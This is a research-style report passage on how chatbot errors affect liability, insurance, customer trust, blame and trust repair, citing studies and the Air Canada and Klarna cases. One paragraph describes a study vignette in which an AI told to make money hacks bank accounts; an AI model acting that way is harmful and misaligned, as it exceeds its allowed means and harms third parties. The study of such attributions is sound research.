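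Insurers long wrote liability policies without mentioning AI, so a policy might cover an AI error because nothing excluded it. Some insurers are now adding exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US market, has offered insurers optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

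Under such a clause, whether the insurer pays could depend on a few facts about the cause. If a bot accurately quotes an outdated page, the company can argue that its loss comes from an editor's mistake. The insurer can reply that an AI system delivered the answer, which may be enough if the exclusion covers any use of AI. In US and English law, the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs may help the company. But the company must first prove that its loss falls within the policy, and it may need the same logs to do that.

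Specialist policies can avoid some of this dispute by insuring measured performance. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from an agreed 95% to 85%, such a policy may pay without anyone having to explain why. It is less useful for a single expensive mistake by a chatbot that is still 95% accurate.

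Rivers could order Air Canada to pay Moffatt without finding out whether the airline's chatbot used AI. If Air Canada had held an ordinary insurance policy with an AI exclusion, its insurer would have had to settle that difficult question before deciding whether to reimburse the airline.

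## How errors and explanations affect trust

Even after a refund for a chatbot's mistake, a customer has to decide whether to believe the chatbot next time. People use "trust" for several parts of that decision. Strictly, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what you need even though you can't check everything it does. Reliance is behaviour, such as buying a ticket because of a chatbot's answer. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends mainly on how often it is right and what happens when it is wrong.

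People's attitudes often differ from their behaviour. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* cites a 2023 survey in which almost two thirds of customers wished companies did not use AI for customer service. Many of them probably rely on it anyway, because companies offer no quicker way to cancel an order, for example.

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its accuracy justifies. Suppose a shop's bot is right about delivery dates 98% of the time and about warranties 70% of the time. A customer with calibrated trust would plan around the delivery date but read the warranty page before buying. Customers seldom know these figures, so they have to judge the bot from a few answers, perhaps an error, and any explanation that comes with it.

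### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react to seeing a program make mistakes. Participants and a statistical model forecast how well MBA students would do, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The participants' forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the state rankings.

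Each participant first saw the model's results, their own, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus pay. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else. The five studies had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This included people who had seen both the model's and the human's results, although 83% of them had watched the model do better. Choosing against the model cost people money; in the first study, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

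Confidence also fell more in the model than in the human forecasts. In the same study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and people who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49, about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Confidence in the human forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

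These experiments compare a program with a person, not a learned model with conventional software. Dietvorst and colleagues define "algorithm" as any forecasting formula or rule based on evidence, which includes a hand-written scorecard as well as a model fitted to data. If the effect applies to all such algorithms, a company has no reason to expect people to be more patient with coded rules than with a learned model.

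Later research found limits to algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This is consistent with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had not seen the model err were also more confident in it than in the human forecasts. In matters of taste, however, earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes.

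*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of rejecting correct advice was about 45% in one group and 44% in the other.

The type of error may affect trust more than the number of errors. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do. They are too quick to conclude that an AI is bad at everything when it fails at something people find easy, and they expect too much of it when it succeeds at something people find hard. A customer who sees a bot miscount the days since a delivery may stop believing its correct summary of the warranty. The same inference would be just as unsafe with conventional software, since a program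 can calculate compound interest perfectly and still list the wrong opening hours.

### Whom people blame

Blame affects trust because it determines what a customer stops using. A customer who blames the bot may ask for an employee, while one who blames the company may shop elsewhere, as some Cursor users did.

In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. They rated only these two, so the result doesn't show how much they would have blamed the company that built the system.

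Some people interviewed for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the programmer, and some blamed the user for carrying on when they could "just walk away". They were judging somebody else's conversation, which makes it easier to find the user foolish. People who act on AI advice themselves may be less self-critical. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measured self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for good outcomes and blame something else for bad ones. Students who used ChatGPT freely averaged 0.42 on its index, compared with 0.21 for students who also had to reflect on their decisions, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations.

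How a bot is described partly affects how much people blame the company. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that people hold the company behind an AI less responsible when the wording presents the AI as an agent. A bot called "Sam" that apologises in the first person uses this kind of wording. But angry customers may judge a business more severely if its chatbot seems human, according to research cited in *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*.

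*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews experiments with mixed results. People blamed automated drivers less than human ones in some experiments and more in others. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner. They had to consider both at once, which may have reminded them that the owner was in charge. A shop might therefore be blamed more for its bot's mistakes when a news report names the shop than when a customer sees only a chat window, but this is a guess, since these experiments did not use refunds or returns.

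### Whether one error damages trust in other systems

People sometimes resent a person's error more than an AI's. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, an experiment with 250 participants, errors by human agents provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI, whether the error was minor or serious.

People seem to generalize more from an AI's error than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, who read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, such as miscalculating someone's disability benefits. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of mistake in a different state.

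| Study | Participants | Another algorithm likely to fail | Another person likely to fail | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security benefits, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Unemployment fraud, technology workers | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate stated | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

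Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much alike. When they told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the rating for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

The effect on trust can be larger than the effect on expected errors. In a study of 200 people, those who had read about a police department's faulty algorithm rated their trust in another department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7. Those who had read about a person's mistake rated their trust in a department that used a person at 4.02, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

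Newer research mostly agrees. Four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from mistakes. The results in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) are mixed. Its first experiment found that one AI's bad behaviour damaged attitudes to other AIs, and one person's damaged attitudes to other people, with no significant difference between the two. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the offender was given a name, and the damage persisted only for AI.

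None of this shows directly how a chatbot's errors affect trust in a company's other systems. Longoni and colleagues asked about other public agencies, which had their own algorithms. If people generalise across agencies, they may well do so within one company. A customer who received a false returns policy from a chatbot might also stop believing the order tracker, even if it is conventional software that works correctly. A competitor's faulty chatbot could likewise reduce trust in a company's own accurate one.

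The evidence is weakest on this report's main comparison, between AI and conventional software. The news articles in Longoni and colleagues' experiments described "an algorithm" without specifying whether it was a learned model or a set of coded rules, so participants could react only to the fact that a machine had done the work. No experiment in this group compares reactions to the same wrong answer when half the participants are told it came from a language model and half that it came from a fixed program.

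Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily by showing customers a false 60-day returns period, varying the stated type of software, and measuring whether customers checked the next answer. They could also vary whether the company named the cause, to test whether explaining a fault keeps customers from leaving. Until someone does this, the claim that customers forgive ordinary bugs more readily than AI errors is a plausible guess. It may be wrong, since a customer who can't log in rarely knows or cares which kind of software is responsible.

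### What repairs trust

Much of the experimental work on repairing trust concerns robots, so it provides limited evidence about refunds. The review in *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, none of which restored trust to its earlier level in experiments with repeated failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that these responses work less well as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler response would have. It is therefore risky to tell customers "This will not happen again" about a learned model's error, because the model's owner can at best show that the error has become rare.

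An apology that accepts responsibility often restores trust better than a denial. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which blaming something outside the robot was the most effective explanation. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* also finds mixed evidence on whether a machine should take the blame. If blaming an outside cause works, a company has a reason to do it even when the claim is false, and customers usually can't check.

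*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot: a stock phrase, an expression of empathy and an explanation of the error. People broadly preferred the explanation, but they did not agree on the best apology for fabricated content, the error they said was most likely to make them stop using the chatbot. One participant contrasted mixing up a time zone with "making an entirely fictional article up". Every version included an apology, so the study cannot show that apologising is better than saying nothing. It also measured which message people liked, which may not predict whether they keep using the chatbot.

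Handing the customer to a person helps with part of the problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, ran two experiments with 236 and 364 participants, who used a shop's chatbot that gave many or few false product details. Some of them then got help from a human agent. This reduced their frustration at not getting useful information, but did not significantly reduce their cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of finding that a bot they had believed reliable was not.

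The chatbot in these experiments gave replies written in advance, because the researchers wanted to control every word. In this report's terms, it was conventional software imitating a language model's mistakes. Customers could not see the difference, and their reactions to the false details are evidence as much about wrong answers in general as about AI.

Customers may also feel reassured just by hearing that a person is involved. In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, with 304 participants, the expected likelihood of failure was 5.39 for another algorithm, 4.60 for another person and 4.30 for an algorithm with human oversight, although participants had no evidence that the oversight worked. A company whose employee has 18 seconds to approve each refund could truthfully claim human oversight and gain trust that its checks do not deserve.

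None of these experiments isolates the effect of compensation. It seems likely to matter, since a customer who is $40 out of pocket may care little about the wording of an apology, but by paying, the company also admits that the error was real. The experiments also don't test evidence of a fix, such as a statement that the company reran the failed question 1,000 times without another error. The closest result is from earlier work cited by Longoni and colleagues, where reliance on an algorithm did not fall further than reliance on a person if the algorithm could learn. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that people generalise from AI errors because they assume AI can't learn from them.

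Companies should be careful how they use that finding. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same after a complaint, so "our assistant has learned from this" would often be false. Telling the customer "We have corrected the returns page and tested the assistant on it" would be more accurate, though perhaps less persuasive.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations affect reliance. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Every participant saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answer, explanation or none, and sources or none.

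| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanations increased reliance whether Theta was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as better calibration requires. Agreement with wrong answers was unusually high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

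These explanations gave reasons for believing an answer but didn't describe how the model had produced it, so the experiment does not show that causal or counterfactual explanations would mislead people in the same way. The explanations tested are still similar to what customers see, because support bots usually add supporting details to their answers. A bot that invents a 60-day returns period and explains that the shop wants customers to have time to try things on will probably convince more people than one that just writes "60 days".

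Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on how trustworthy the system is. If p is the share of the bot's answers that are right, then

share of people who end up right = p × agreement with right answers + (1 − p) × disagreement with wrong answers

When a bot is right half the time, adding an explanation raises the share of answers that people correctly accept or reject from 44.5% to 47.7%, while adding sources instead raises it to 52.6%. If the bot were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, an explanation would raise the share from about 65% to 75%, and sources would raise it only to 71%. With an accurate bot, the bigger danger is that people reject good answers. But an explanation also raises the share of people who believe a wrong answer when they receive one from 78.2% to 82.8%, so a company that wants to protect those people would do better to provide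 sources.

Sources also have limits, since 189 of the experiment's 308 participants never clicked on one. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a link to the page with the airline's actual rule, but Moffatt still relied on the chatbot's answer. Contradictions helped some people notice errors. Agreement with a wrong answer was 83.3% when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. As models get better at writing consistent text, customers will lose this clue to the false answers that remain.

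### Companies as users of AI

Companies also decide how much to trust AI, and they can judge this better than their customers can because they can run test conversations, read complaints and compare the bot with their employees. A company can learn that its bot gets, say, 2% of warranty questions wrong without understanding the model's weights, though it may need an explanation to predict how the bot will handle a new product.

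Many companies start relying on AI before they have such evidence. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives. In the survey, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and companies had extended just 16% across the whole business. These figures cover investment, returns and rollout rather than errors, so they don't show how many projects disappointed because nobody could explain what the system did.

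Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a business that reconsidered replacing human agents with AI. In 2024 it said that its chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 human agents, and it had also stopped hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

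The change was smaller than many headlines implied. The new arrangement began with two freelance agents, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "still AI-first". heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that several thousand human agents had been available to customers all along. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began giving early users an AI assistant that can help with returns and bookings.

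Siemiatkowski gave cost and quality as his reasons, not an inability to explain the bot's mistakes. An outside test also makes it doubtful that explaining mistakes was the main problem. Gergely Orosz, who writes about technology, tried the bot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed harder questions to a person. He praised it for not making things up but called it "underwhelming". A bot that mostly quotes documents is fairly easy to check and explain, but customers with unusual problems would still want to talk to somebody who could solve them.
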